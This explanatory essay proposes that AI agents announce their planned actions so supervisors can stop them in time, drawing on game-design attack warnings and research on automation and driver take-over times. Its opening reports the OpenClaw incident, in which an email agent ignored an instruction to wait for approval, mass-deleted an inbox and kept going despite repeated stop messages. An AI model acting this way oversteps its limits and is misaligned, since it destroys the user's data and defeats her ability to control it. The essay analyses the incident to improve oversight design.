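# Designing AI agents that telegraph their intentions so that people can intervene in time

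## What telegraphing an action means, and why stopping an agent depends on it

To telegraph an action is to reveal it before carrying it out. Boxers train themselves not to do this, but game designers make enemies do it so that players can see a blow coming and dodge. In AI, the idea applies to *agents*, which are AI systems or robots that carry out actions themselves, over several steps, with limited supervision. A *telegraph* is a signal that comes before an action and shows what the action will be. The *supervisor* is the person whose job is to notice the telegraph and intervene if the action is wrong. A telegraph does little good unless the supervisor also has a working way to stop the action, as an accident with an email inbox showed in February 2026.

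### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. It ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it orders from her phone over WhatsApp. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

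The agent started deleting anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post. She ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed the processes there. Her post had drawn close to 10 million views by the time *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) described the episode.

In *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes part of the exchange from Yue's screenshots. OpenClaw posted a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that was not already on its keep list. Yue answered "Do not do that," and then "Stop don't do anything." OpenClaw next wrote about fetching all the remaining old mail and looping until none of it was left. She typed "STOP OPENCLAW," but the deletions continued. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, OpenClaw admitted that it did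 and said it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails." According to some accounts, the whole inbox was gone. The smaller figure is more specific, but it comes from the agent's own description of what it had done, which is not the most reliable source.

Yue believed the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, in its context window, which includes both the user's instructions and everything the agent reads. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older text and loses some of it, which is called compaction. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she thought this had removed her instruction. She was not sure this was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys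 to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, and wondering whether she had missed one.

### The chain from signal to stop

Several parts of the intervention worked that day. OpenClaw put its plan in plain English where Yue could see it, whether or not anyone had designed those messages as a warning. She was looking at her phone, understood what the plan meant for her email, and immediately decided against it. An intervention needs a signal, a person who notices and understands it, and a decision to stop. It then needs a *stop path*, the channel through which that decision reaches the agent and takes effect, and enough time for the whole sequence.

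Yue tried to stop the agent through the chat, which was within reach, but that had no effect. She had to get to the Mac mini to stop it.

The reason the chat failed is partly a matter of inference. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If so, ordinary software catches that word and ends the run, however the language model would have interpreted the message. But none of the three messages that Landymore quotes was a plain "stop". Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for test version 2026.2.24, a number that matches the day after the date on Yue's post, add phrases to the list that aborts a run. The new phrases include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which correspond to two of her messages. The incident does not appear in the notes, so the connection is a guess, though a plausible one. Her other message, "Stop don't do anything," is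 not among the phrases listed, and the software still requires a stop phrase to be the entire message.

On that reading, Yue had a working emergency stop but failed to trigger it because her message was off by a couple of words. It is strange to expect someone watching their email vanish to remember the approved wording. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT built a system for controlling a remote manipulator arm with a simpler solution that didn't depend on wording. The operator could interrupt an automatic sequence by pulling on the control stick, or could press a STOP button, after which nothing moved until the operator signalled again.

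That leaves time. The *response window* is the time between the moment a supervisor can first perceive a telegraph and the moment when nobody can stop the action any more. For an intervention to succeed, the steps have to fit inside it:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect ≤ response window

In Yue's case the first three terms seem to have been small, and the last one included a run to another machine. News accounts give no timings, so we can't tell from them how long the window was. A bulk deletion is hundreds of small actions, each with its own window, so stopping the agent late still saved whatever it had not yet reached. A single bank transfer or published post can't be partly prevented in this way.

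The risks of failure at each step also compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal, the supervisor's understanding of it, the decision and the stop path each work nine times out of ten, independently. All four then work together only about two times in three, without counting the cases where time runs out. Improving the telegraph alone can raise only one of those four chances, and Yue's telegraph was already about as clear as one can be.

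### Approval gates and veto windows

A designer can let a supervisor stop an action in two ways, which differ in what happens if the supervisor doesn't respond. An *approval gate* holds the action until a person approves it, as when a banking app holds a transfer until the customer taps "confirm". A *veto window* lets the action go ahead after a set time unless a person objects, as when a computer displays a notice that it will restart in fifteen minutes to install updates unless the user postpones. If the user is at lunch, the transfer waits, but the computer restarts and loses any unsaved work.

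An approval gate largely removes the time pressure on the supervisor, but the agent sits idle whenever the supervisor is busy. It also uses up the supervisor's attention. An agent that asks permission for every email encourages *habituation*, the decline in attention to a signal that appears often and seldom matters, and a person who has tapped "yes" two hundred times may not read the next request. A veto window lets routine work continue without approval, but every step in the chain must then work before the deadline, and the supervisor must be present.

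Both arrangements appear on a scale from the early days of computer control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater machines that a person directs from a distance. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard to steer every movement by hand. One answer was to let a computer run the machine for short stretches under restricted conditions, while a person planned the work, watched it and took over when necessary. People now use software agents in a similar way. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does the entire job unassisted.

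Their original table took up three pages, and most later writers use a shortened version. In the shortened version, level 5 is an approval gate, where the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves. Level 6 is a veto window, where the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out automatically. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human, who learns of the action too late to prevent it.

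Levels 5 and 6 sit next to each other, which makes the difference look like a small increase in automation. But if the supervisor isn't paying attention, the system does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead with its plan at level 6. Critics have faulted the scale for offering little help with actual designs, although Sheridan and Verplank had not meant it as a design guide. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed looking separately at four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Yue's request fits this scheme rather well, since she wanted OpenClaw to read and sort the inbox by itself but to carry out nothing without her approval.

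She had asked for an approval gate, but after compaction she had something closer to a broken veto window. The agent announced what it was going to do, but there was no set waiting period and she had no veto that worked from where she was. The gate had existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so it disappeared when compaction removed that sentence.

OpenClaw's fix was another written instruction, a rule saved to its memory file to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute," as Windows Central reports. This is an improvement because text in that file effectively survives compaction, but the agent still has to read the rule and follow it. A gate built into the surrounding software would block the delete command until a person approved it. *Losing the Agent Game*, an opinion piece by Conway prompted by the incident, dismisses such instructions as "cheap talk", the game theorist's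 term for messages that commit nobody to anything. Conway would require a second key-holder for irreversible actions and build in delays before actions take effect, which amounts to an approval gate for the worst cases and something like a veto window as the default. The piece offers no data, but its point about where the gate should sit fits what happened to Yue.

### From animation to automated teammates

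Long before software agents existed, animators at Walt Disney's studio developed ways to prepare viewers for a character's action before it happens. They called this anticipation, and it became one of the twelve principles of animation. Jungbluth (2010), in *Adding Weight to Your Game Design Part 2*, gives the example of a baseball pitcher winding up before releasing the ball. From the first frame of the wind-up, the batter knows what is coming and starts working out how to react. Without the wind-up, the action is confusing because the viewer cannot see how the character got from one position to the next.

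In games, this affects how people play, not only how a movement looks. In Jungbluth's account, an enemy that rears back before striking gives the player a "tell", which the player uses to judge when the attack will land and how to respond. A longer wind-up also leads the player to expect a heavier blow.

Entertainers are free to telegraph one action and perform another. Jungbluth recalls a Disney short in which Goofy goes through an enormous wind-up and then gently flicks the ball forward, which gets a laugh because the signal was wrong. The joke lacks *fidelity*, the degree to which the action taken matches the action telegraphed, but a supervisor needs it. OpenClaw's fidelity seems to have been high, since it posted a plan to trash old mail in bulk and then did so.

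Robotics researchers have since looked for movements that reveal a machine's goal, and they distinguish legible behaviour from predictable behaviour. Behaviour is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly. It is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A driver who drifts to the edge of the lane well before a turning is legible to the driver behind. A taxi that takes the usual road to the airport is predictable to the passenger who asked to go there, but a pedestrian may not be able to tell where it is going. A supervisor often has to infer what an agent is trying to do, so predictability alone is not always enough.

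People who study cockpits and control rooms arrived at a similar demand for safety reasons. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues, including David Woods, listed ten challenges for making automation a good team member, the fifth of which is that agents must make their status and intentions obvious to their teammates. Their main evidence came from airliners, where highly automated flight systems often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also described automation that silently compensates for a problem such as ice on one wing. The crew notices nothing wrong until the system nears the limit of what it can correct, and then has to take over late and unprepared. If the system had telegraphed what it was doing, the crew would have had more time to respond.

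Klein and colleagues thought agents needed to do more than send signals. In the same list, they also ask that agents be predictable, that people be able to redirect them, that agents help manage everyone's attention, and that coordination take little effort. They were wary of simple alarms, which tend to go off either too early and too often or too late. In one of their examples, an important event appeared on a large shared display during an army exercise, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a particular staff member had seen it, so he phoned to check.

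The ten challenges rest on what is called the Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work together that requires anyone who intends to drop out to tell the others. If Yue's diagnosis is right, OpenClaw stopped working under her instruction at compaction, and she had no warning of the change. A notice that the agent no longer held the order "don't action" would have been a more useful signal than the plan to trash everything, and it would have come earlier.

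Using game-style telegraphs to oversee AI agents is a design proposal that draws on several fields, most of them concerned with other problems. A game's designer wants the player to be able to win, and the player is watching the enemy, expects an attack, and can try again after misreading it. Someone supervising an agent may be answering email, may meet a given harmful action only once, and may be relying on a system whose training gave it no particular reason to signal truthfully. To find out whether telegraphing still works under these conditions, studies need to measure how often supervisors stop a wrong action in time when the agent telegraphs it, compared with when it acts unannounced or waits at an approval gate. They also need to measure how much attention the telegraph takes and how much delay it adds.

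## How game designers make enemy attacks readable

Designers of action games call an enemy's attack readable when a player can see it coming and work out a response before it lands. They care about this because players who keep dying to attacks they couldn't anticipate get angry or give up. Designers have settled on a common way of building attacks and some working rules for the warnings. They made those rules for players who expect a fight, so anyone applying them to the oversight of AI agents has to check what each rule depends on.

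### The phases of an attack

An enemy attack begins before the player can see it. Signals and Light's *What IS an enemy attack?*, an essay by a designer of big-budget action games, lists the hidden steps: the enemy finds a target, gets the game's permission to attack, picks a move and gets into range. The enemy then performs the anticipation, a visible build-up such as raising a club.

The anticipation is the telegraph that lets the player know a specific attack is coming. According to *combat design in video games* (2021), an article reposted from the design site GD Keys, the player can then retreat, block, dodge, or gamble on hitting the enemy first to interrupt the attack.

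The strike follows the wind-up and should last only a few frames. (A frame is a single image on the screen, and games usually draw 30 or 60 a second.) If the strike is slow or wavering, the player can't tell when it will land. In Nioh, a game about fighting Japanese demons, one demon uses its whole body to heave an enormous axe around, then swings it implausibly fast for something that struggled to lift it. The GD Keys article defends the bad physics because the sudden change in speed shows the player where the warning ends and the danger begins. The wind-up looks rather like an attack itself, so Nioh also draws a trail behind the weapon, but only during the dangerous part.

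Both the Nioh demon and Hornet, a boss in Hollow Knight, commit to a strike once it starts. The demon doesn't turn to follow a player who has moved, and Hornet dives to the spot where the player stood when the dive began. Signals and Light notes that in other games an attacker may keep turning towards its target until the attack is over. But dodging works best against an attack that can no longer change. An agent that revises its announced plan halfway through is harder to supervise for the same reason, since whoever let the first plan pass doesn't know about the second. The agent therefore needs to telegraph the revised plan too.

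Some attacks contain several hits. The gaps between hits may include a new wind-up, or may be so short that the player can hardly react. If they are that short, the first wind-up has to serve as the warning for all the hits. Sun and Zagal (2026) explain in *Combat System Design for Action Games* that a well-timed roll in the Dark Souls games makes the player briefly invulnerable, but the next hit may arrive before the player can roll again. The player therefore has to roll in a direction that is also safe from the second hit. An agent that runs a batch of actions could stop between them and announce the next few.

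The last phase is the recovery, when the enemy returns to rest and the player learns that it is safe to hit back, heal or think. A recovery can take a single frame or ten seconds, depending on how large an opening the designer wants to give. In Hollow Knight, Hornet has a move in which she whirls her weapon around her for about a second and then takes nearly another second to recover. Healing keeps the player in place for a second and a half, and the GD Keys article concludes that the designers left this gap for healing on purpose, which is an outsider's reading of the timings but a convincing one.

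Unlike a game enemy that has to regain its balance after an attack, an agent can delete a file and start its next step immediately. Designers have to add a pause if supervisors are to have time to check what one step did before the next one starts.

### Four rules for a fair warning

Each attack should have its own pose. The GD Keys article recommends making an enemy's wind-ups drastically different from one another, because players miss subtle differences during a fight. The pose should also hint at what follows, as when someone swings an axe back before splitting a log. Cuphead, a game drawn like a 1930s cartoon, wildly exaggerates these poses. Hornet is small and has few features, so her designers gave her a different outline for each attack.

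A warning that is clear by itself can still be confused with another. In *Boss Design*, Birkhead (2011) gives the example of a hypothetical giant crab that raises its right claw overhead and clicks it before one attack, and draws the same claw back and makes a chittering noise before the other. Both movements are big and each has its own sound, but the sounds are similar, and a player who isn't looking straight at the claw sees only that it is moving. Designers therefore have to compare all the warnings with one another. A software agent's requests can be confused in the same way. A request to delete temporary files and a request to delete family photographs may appear in identical boxes and differ by one folder name.

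More dangerous attacks should also have longer warnings. The GD Keys article, which treats Hollow Knight as if it ran at 30 frames a second, gives Hornet's short-range dash a wind-up of 15 frames, or half a second. Her throw, which crosses most of the arena, has a wind-up of 20 frames, and the dive aimed at the player's exact position has a much longer wind-up. Designers also give more time to players who are still learning. *DSLE* (2026), which turns boss fights from Dark Souls into a learning environment for AI players, describes the tutorial boss as slow and heavily telegraphed.

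The size of a warning matters as well as its length. Kei Kubodera, who worked on the difficult game Death's Gambit, argued in Game Developer in 2022 that the damage an attack does should match how dangerous it looks. Players won't forgive a death from an attack that looked minor. An agent's designer could apply this by giving a reversible change a small notice and a short veto window, and a large payment a prominent notice and a long window.

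Players must also know an answer to the attack. Sekiro, a sword-fighting game from the makers of Dark Souls, has a special class of attacks that each require a particular counter. When an enemy starts one, the game plays a sound and displays the character 危, meaning danger. The symbol is the same every time, so the player has to look at the enemy's pose to find out what to do:

| Pose after the danger symbol | Attack | Player's answer |
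|---|---|---|
| Weapon ready to thrust | Thrust | A special move called the mikiri counter |
| Open hands | Grab | Sidestep |
| Weapon reeled back | Sweep | Jump |

An enemy that shows open hands never switches to a sweep. Kubodera guesses that the studio added the symbol because players could take in only so much in such a fast fight, and every attack was starting to look the same. Players might not look at the pose in time without the symbol to alert them, but they still need the pose to know what to do.

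Like a game that pairs a general alarm with a specific pose, an AI agent could show one distinctive alert for every irreversible action, with a plain statement beside it of what the action does, such as "sends this message to 400 customers". The alert would have to stay rare so that people don't learn to ignore it.

People also need to see which responses are available. Birkhead recalls the first playtest of a sea-monster boss in a God of War game. The arena had a crane wheel that was useful only once the monster was down, but players could turn it at any time. They kept turning it, even though the team had given the monster special attacks to smash anyone who touched it. The team fixed the problem by surrounding the wheel with a wooden railing that broke when the monster first fell. Summer Yue's chat window similarly offered her a response that didn't work when she tried it.

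Finally, a player who responds correctly to an attack should take no damage. After its horizontal swing, the Nioh demon chops straight down, but the chop lands only on a player the swing has already hit. The anonymous design notes *enemy intent telegraph* call it a breach of contract when a player dodges and is then hit by a second, unannounced attack. Similarly, when a supervisor tells an agent to stop in time, the agent should stop both the action and any steps already queued behind it.

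### How Slay the Spire came to show its enemies' plans

Slay the Spire is a card game in which the player fights up through a tower with a growing deck, and death ends the attempt. Players and enemies take turns, so nobody has to react quickly, and the history of the game's telegraphs is therefore mostly about what they should contain. Wiltshire learned that history from the game's two makers, Casey Yano and Anthony Giovannetti, for *Why revealing all is the secret of Slay The Spire's success*.

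In a prototype from September 2015, enemies acted at random and players couldn't predict their moves. Yano called the choice between attacking and defending "a guessing game". Many role-playing games also hide enemy moves, but their players can reload a save or come back stronger. In this prototype, a few bad guesses could ruin everything. Players knew the enemy would act next, but they needed to know what it would do. A supervisor who sees only that an agent is "working" also can't tell what it will do next.

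By March 2016 the game had a line of text at the top of the screen describing the enemy's next move. Players could now decide whether to defend or put everything into attacking, and the text could express complicated conditions, such as a special effect triggered by exactly seven points of damage. But the line only had room for one enemy's plan. When there were several enemies, players had to click on each in turn to read its plan, and playtesters kept playing cards on the wrong one. The problem was the text's position. Someone supervising five agents through one shared message feed could easily make the same mistake and stop the wrong agent.

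Yano and Giovannetti replaced the text with icons that were always visible for every enemy. This lost some nuance, but they thought it was well worth it. They hesitated to show exact damage because an early version had felt like a maths exercise, and Yano, who liked to play fast, found that numbers interrupted his flow. Instead, they tried using icons to show ranges of damage. A small sword meant up to 5 points, a bigger sword meant 5 to 10, and so on through a scimitar, a butcher's knife and an axe to a scythe, which meant 25 or more.

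This was supposed to save players from calculating, but it made them think harder. They wondered whether the damage was random and whether they should work out probabilities. The game had an exact number but didn't show it, which looked to players just like real uncertainty. An agent's notice that it "may change several files" has the same defect, because the supervisor can't tell whether the agent has no exact number or the interface left it out.

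Then Yano and Giovannetti tested exact numbers on their most devoted playtesters, who had hundreds of hours in the game. These players liked the change immediately, but their results stayed the same because they had already memorised nearly every value. At game shows, the pair saw large differences between newcomers who had the numbers and those who didn't, and no playtester wanted to go back to playing without them.

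Showing the numbers also made players bolder. They no longer had to defend every turn in case an attack was coming, so they attacked more and used more high-energy cards whose benefits came later. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Slay The Spire saved digital card games from stagnation*, Giovannetti credits the system with giving players "perfect information" and widening their strategies. Similarly, a supervisor who can see exactly what an agent is about to do may be willing to approve more of its actions.

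Exact numbers were unusually helpful here because attack and defence use the same units. A player with 8 points of block who faces 12 points of damage knows at once that 4 will get through. No single number measures the harm in an agent's next action, but the amount of money involved, the number of records affected and whether anyone can undo the action would cover much of it.

### Too many warnings, and warnings held too long

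Even good telegraphs can become hard to read when too many appear at once. In a 2013 dissertation on visual design in action games, Milam describes players who feel overwhelmed, miss important elements or take the wrong action. The anonymous design notes describe a hypothetical boss with twelve simultaneous tells, which nobody could read, and report complaints about this problem in Path of Exile 2.

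The variety of enemies seems to matter as well as their number. Kubodera attributes the reputation of Ornstein and Smough, two Dark Souls bosses who fight together, to how hard it is to learn two sets of patterns at once. Two copies of the same boss are easier, since the player has only one set to learn.

Designers keep crowds of enemies readable by limiting simultaneous attacks. Signals and Light describes a common system of "attack tickets". If five tickets are available, five enemies can each start a small attack that uses one, or one enemy can start a big attack that uses all five while the others wait. Some games require more tickets for an attack from behind, where the player can't see the wind-up. Similarly, a supervisor responsible for twenty AI agents could have a fixed number of slots for risky actions awaiting a possible veto, with the riskiest actions taking all of them. The agents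 would lose some time waiting for slots.

Wind-ups can also be too long. Birkhead finds that extra warning time helps only up to about two seconds, and that one to one and a half seconds works best. Beyond that, he can no longer react by feel and has to start counting. This is one designer's experience with fast combat, so it doesn't show that people should get at most two seconds to read an agent's plan.

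Elden Ring deliberately exploits the effect. *Elden Ring's delayed attacks pummel players and become a meme* (Mosier, 2022) describes Margit, a boss who raises his weapon and sometimes strikes at once. At other times he holds it up and follows the player, then hits anyone who panics and rolls too soon. Occasionally he doesn't strike at all. Players joked about the timing by writing attack rhythms as strings of numbers separated by long dashes.

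Margit's pose shows which attack is coming but not when it will land. That hurts a player because a roll protects for only a moment. A supervisor who vetoes an agent's action early should lose nothing, provided the veto stays in force until the agent drops the action. The greater risk is that during a long, indefinite delay the supervisor turns to something else or the situation changes. A visible countdown would help keep the supervisor's attention, and a new announcement would help if the situation changes.

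### What researchers took from games for robots

*I See You!*, a paper by Rueben, Horrocks and colleagues from the 2022 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, searches videogames for ideas that designers of robots and virtual assistants could reuse. It studies sight cues, meaning anything that lets a player know what a character can see or has seen. Examples include a guard turning his head towards the player and the music changing when a monster notices someone.

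The researchers collected 60 cues from 39 games and two game series, released between 1975 and 2020. They started from games they knew, played them or watched recordings, and described each cue by answering the same questions: who gives it, what it shows, whether it identifies the character doing the seeing, and how it looks or sounds. They grouped the answers into themes, went back to the games, and revised the groups. They stopped when new cues no longer differed much from those they had. The collection is meant to show the range of cues, so it can't show how common or effective each type is.

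The resulting framework is a table that designers can search by any of its categories. It lists visual and audio cues, such as gestures, icons, light beams, speech and music, and marks whether each can show that an agent has noticed something and whether it can show where the agent is able to look. The researchers give game examples for some combinations and judge the rest feasible, uncertain or not feasible. For instance, a change of music can reveal that something has spotted the player, but not where it is looking.

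They observe that some cues never identify who has seen the player. Fallout 3 displays the word "caution" without pointing to an enemy, and the text line in Slay the Spire failed because of the same gap. They also observe that other games add a stage between unseen and seen. In Mark of the Ninja, a suspicious guard gets a question mark over his head with a timer in it, and the player has until it runs out to hide. The timer shows the player the response window, which Margit's attacks hide.

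Knowing what an agent has perceived often helps people guess what it will do next, though the two are different. For a software agent, the useful cue might be which instructions and files are currently in its context.

Rueben and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their work. Most of the characters whose vision they studied are enemies, so many cues are urgent or threatening, which would be odd in a helpful robot. They considered only vision. They hadn't played all the games and were unsure how to read some cues on video. Even acclaimed games can be badly designed. In EverQuest, players find the edge of a monster's vision only by crossing it and being chased. Some cues make sense only to experienced players, who know that a monster running in an odd direction is heading for the nearest staircase to reach them. The team didn't test any of the cues on people working with robots.

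### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this rests on designers' accounts of their own work and on playtests. Playtesting provides evidence because designers watch many people fail and change the game until they fail less. But the accounts rarely include numbers, and successful games get most of the attention. The closest thing to an experiment was a comparison at game shows of Slay the Spire with and without exact numbers, but the only remaining evidence of the result is the makers' memory of a big difference. Sun and Zagal's academic analysis adds limited independent support, since it draws on six well-rated games and writing by designers and players, and its passage on telegraphs cites Kubodera.

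In *Designing for Response Tasks*, Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather (2025) found few formal experiments on response time in games and ran one of their own. Their 25 participants pressed a button when a moving marker entered a target zone on a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a circular dial or a pulsating ring. They were least accurate with the ring, and most said the dial was easiest. The results may help someone design a countdown, but the participants weren't reading an opponent's intentions.

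*Play with my Expectations* (Halbhuber, Thomaschke and colleagues, 2023) came closer to how players learn a boss's habits. In its shooting game, a target appeared in one of four places after one of four delays, from 0.2 to 2 seconds. Each delay was followed by a target in a particular place 80 per cent of the time. The researchers analysed the 25 players who hadn't noticed the pattern. These players shot 32 milliseconds faster when the target appeared in the place that usually followed the delay, and they made no more errors. People can evidently learn a timing cue without knowing it. This may partly explain why Margit's irregular pauses are so hard to handle, although the experiment didn't test that, and 32 milliseconds is a tiny gain.

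Neither experiment compared the same attack with and without its wind-up. Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather also cite an older laboratory study in which a visual warning made people respond faster when they needed to, but also made them respond more often when they should have done nothing.

### Where the comparison with games weakens

That last result matters more for supervisors than for players. In a boss fight every attack is hostile, so the player never has to consider whether to let one land. Most of an agent's actions are what its user wanted, so the supervisor has to pick out the rare wrong one, and games offer almost no practice at this.

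A player is also watching, whereas a supervisor may have handed work to an agent precisely in order to look at something else.

Hornet has only four attacks, so a player can learn the silhouette of each. An agent with access to a computer can do thousands of different things, too many for a designer to give each its own signal. Designers might manage separate signals for categories of action, such as deleting, paying, sending and publishing, but the details would still have to be in words, which take longer to read than an enemy's pose.

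Players also learn to read attacks by dying and trying again. The GD Keys article says a good wind-up should make sense the first time, but Kubodera describes players breaking patterns down over repeated attempts until the answers feel like muscle memory. A company can't let its staff learn to recognise bad bank transfers this way, because it would lose money on each failed attempt. It could instead let them practise on a simulated agent that makes planned mistakes, which would give them some of the benefit players get from repetition.

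Game designers sometimes want their warnings to be hard to use. To raise the difficulty, Kubodera suggests faster attacks, shorter openings and changes to timings that players have already learned. Birkhead says a designer may sometimes want to make a warning less clear. He also admires how God of War bosses batter the hero spectacularly but do little damage, which makes players feel in more danger than they are. Perron's *Sign of a Threat* studies the power of warnings to frighten players in survival horror games. If an AI agent's alarms exaggerated the danger every day, its supervisor would soon learn to discount them.

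Players also respond differently from supervisors. A player can dodge and let the attack hit empty ground, but a supervisor usually can't move an inbox out of the agent's way and has to stop the agent.

A game enemy's wind-up is also a reliable warning because the designer builds it and the strike as parts of one animation. An enemy that raises its axe will swing it unless the designer has decided otherwise. A language model produces the description of its next step separately from the command that carries it out, so the two can disagree. Software can partly prevent this by holding the command and building the notice from it, so that the supervisor sees details such as the recipients and amount the system will use.

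## How much time a person needs to respond

A player who sees an enemy raise an axe needs time to react and then time to block with a shield. The GD Keys article *combat design in video games* adds these two times together. It allows 0.25 seconds for the player's reaction, or about 8 frames at 30 frames per second. If a block takes effect 10 frames after the button press, the attack's wind-up has to last at least 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds. Designers then add a buffer, whose size determines how hard the attack is to respond to.

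Someone supervising an agent must likewise notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and stop the agent within the response window, but these steps take much longer. Stopping includes both the time the supervisor takes to act, which a stop button within reach shortens, and the time the system takes to halt, which only a change to the software can shorten.

### Reacting, choosing and understanding

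The designers' quarter of a second is close to what psychologists measure in laboratories. Someone who rests a finger on a button and waits for a light usually presses it within 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. This is about the easiest kind of response, because the person is watching, knows what the signal will be and has only one thing to do.

Having to choose takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick showed that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of possible signals, a pattern that psychologists call Hick's law:

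reaction time = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response. The constant a covers the parts of the task that don't involve choosing, such as moving the finger, and b is often around 0.15 seconds. Going from one possible attack to four, which is how many Hornet has in Hollow Knight, therefore adds about 0.2 seconds, or 6 frames. Practice shrinks the effect. The law describes quick responses to simple signals, so a designer can't use it to estimate how long people take to read a message and think about it.

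The machine adds its own delay. The GD Keys article gives the lag between a button press and the game's response as less than a tenth of a second in Hollow Knight and 0.16 seconds in Grand Theft Auto IV. Its author once worked on a game that waited 10 frames after every press to distinguish a tap from a hold. The lag can be far longer in software agents. If an agent reads new messages only between steps, a "stop" sent during a two-minute step has no effect for up to two minutes.

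Adding 6 frames for choosing and 3 for lag raises the 18-frame minimum to 27 frames, or 0.9 seconds. Hornet's shortest wind-up is 15 frames, but players can still survive it, partly because they have practised and partly because jumping clear may be quicker than that slow block.

Understanding can take much longer than any of this, especially if supervisors have to work out something the display doesn't show. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The ship's combat system had correct altitude data showing the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display had no indicator for the rate of change, so to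 find out whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to subtract readings taken at different times in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. An engineer with combat experience had argued loudly for such an indicator during the system's development.

Another possible explanation for the mistake is that the system had silently reassigned the airliner's track number to a different aircraft that really was descending. In either case, the crew had several minutes and a system that contained the right answer, and they still got it wrong. An agent's notice should state the change so that readers don't have to calculate it. "Deletes 340 of 352 customer records" can be understood in a moment, whereas "customer file will contain 12 records" is alarming only to someone who remembers how many there were before.

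### Drivers who have to take back control

There is a lot of data on a harder task, taking over control of a partly automated car. At some levels of automation, the driver is allowed to look away from the road, and the car issues a take-over request when it reaches its limits. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the request, or from the road event that required a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

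Across 520 experimental conditions, the average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, about eleven times the designers' figure for reaction time. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That spread is between conditions, so it doesn't show how much drivers in the same situation differ.

A good part of the delay was physical. In studies that made the comparison directly, drivers holding a phone or tablet took an average of 1.33 seconds longer than drivers who were not. The effect was closer to half a second in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the studies, but holding a device slowed people down in every analysis. A visual task that left the hands free added only about 0.3 seconds. In one experiment cited in the meta-analysis, moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving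 and processing the request.

Drivers got faster with practice, responding a second sooner the second time they had to take over. In the few studies that compared types of alert, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, presumably because a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a light. Estimates of how much an alert helps vary considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that having one saved 0.58 seconds on average, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a 64.7 per cent reduction in take-over time.

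Drivers also took longer to respond when they had more time available. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers with 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds available took 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds on average. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took nearly 20 seconds. They could have responded faster, but a driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel, and will probably drive better as a result. A designer therefore can't find the shortest safe window by timing people who are in no hurry. Fast responses aren't always good either, since some of the quickest take-overs involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

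| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Press a button when a light comes on | 0.2 to 0.25 seconds |
| Brake for a bright red stop sign in an experiment | 0.87 seconds |
| Take over from an automated car, across 520 conditions | 2.72 seconds |
| Take over during a 60-second countdown | 19.8 seconds |

Average response times are a poor guide to how long a window should be, because the accidents come from the slowest people. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed 38 seconds. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and people may feel less need to hurry.

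A supervisor needs even more time. Suppose an agent announces a payment to a new supplier in a 60-word message. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so reading it takes 15 seconds. Finding the invoice and checking the account number takes two minutes, opening the right screen and pressing "stop" takes 10 seconds, and the agent needs another 20 seconds to finish its current step. These figures are invented but not excessive, and they add up to 2 minutes 45 seconds. That total excludes the time the supervisor takes to notice the message.

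### A supervisor who is not watching

Even people at the controls can be slow to notice that something is wrong. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach that left them short of time. They meant to send the aircraft to a navigation point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft was descending over mountains when it began turning almost all the way round. The pilots took nearly a minute to realise they were heading the wrong way (Olson, 2001, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*), and the aircraft then hit a mountain.

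An office worker who has handed a job to an agent may go much longer than that without checking on it. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how this affects a veto window, though nobody has tested the model on real supervisors.

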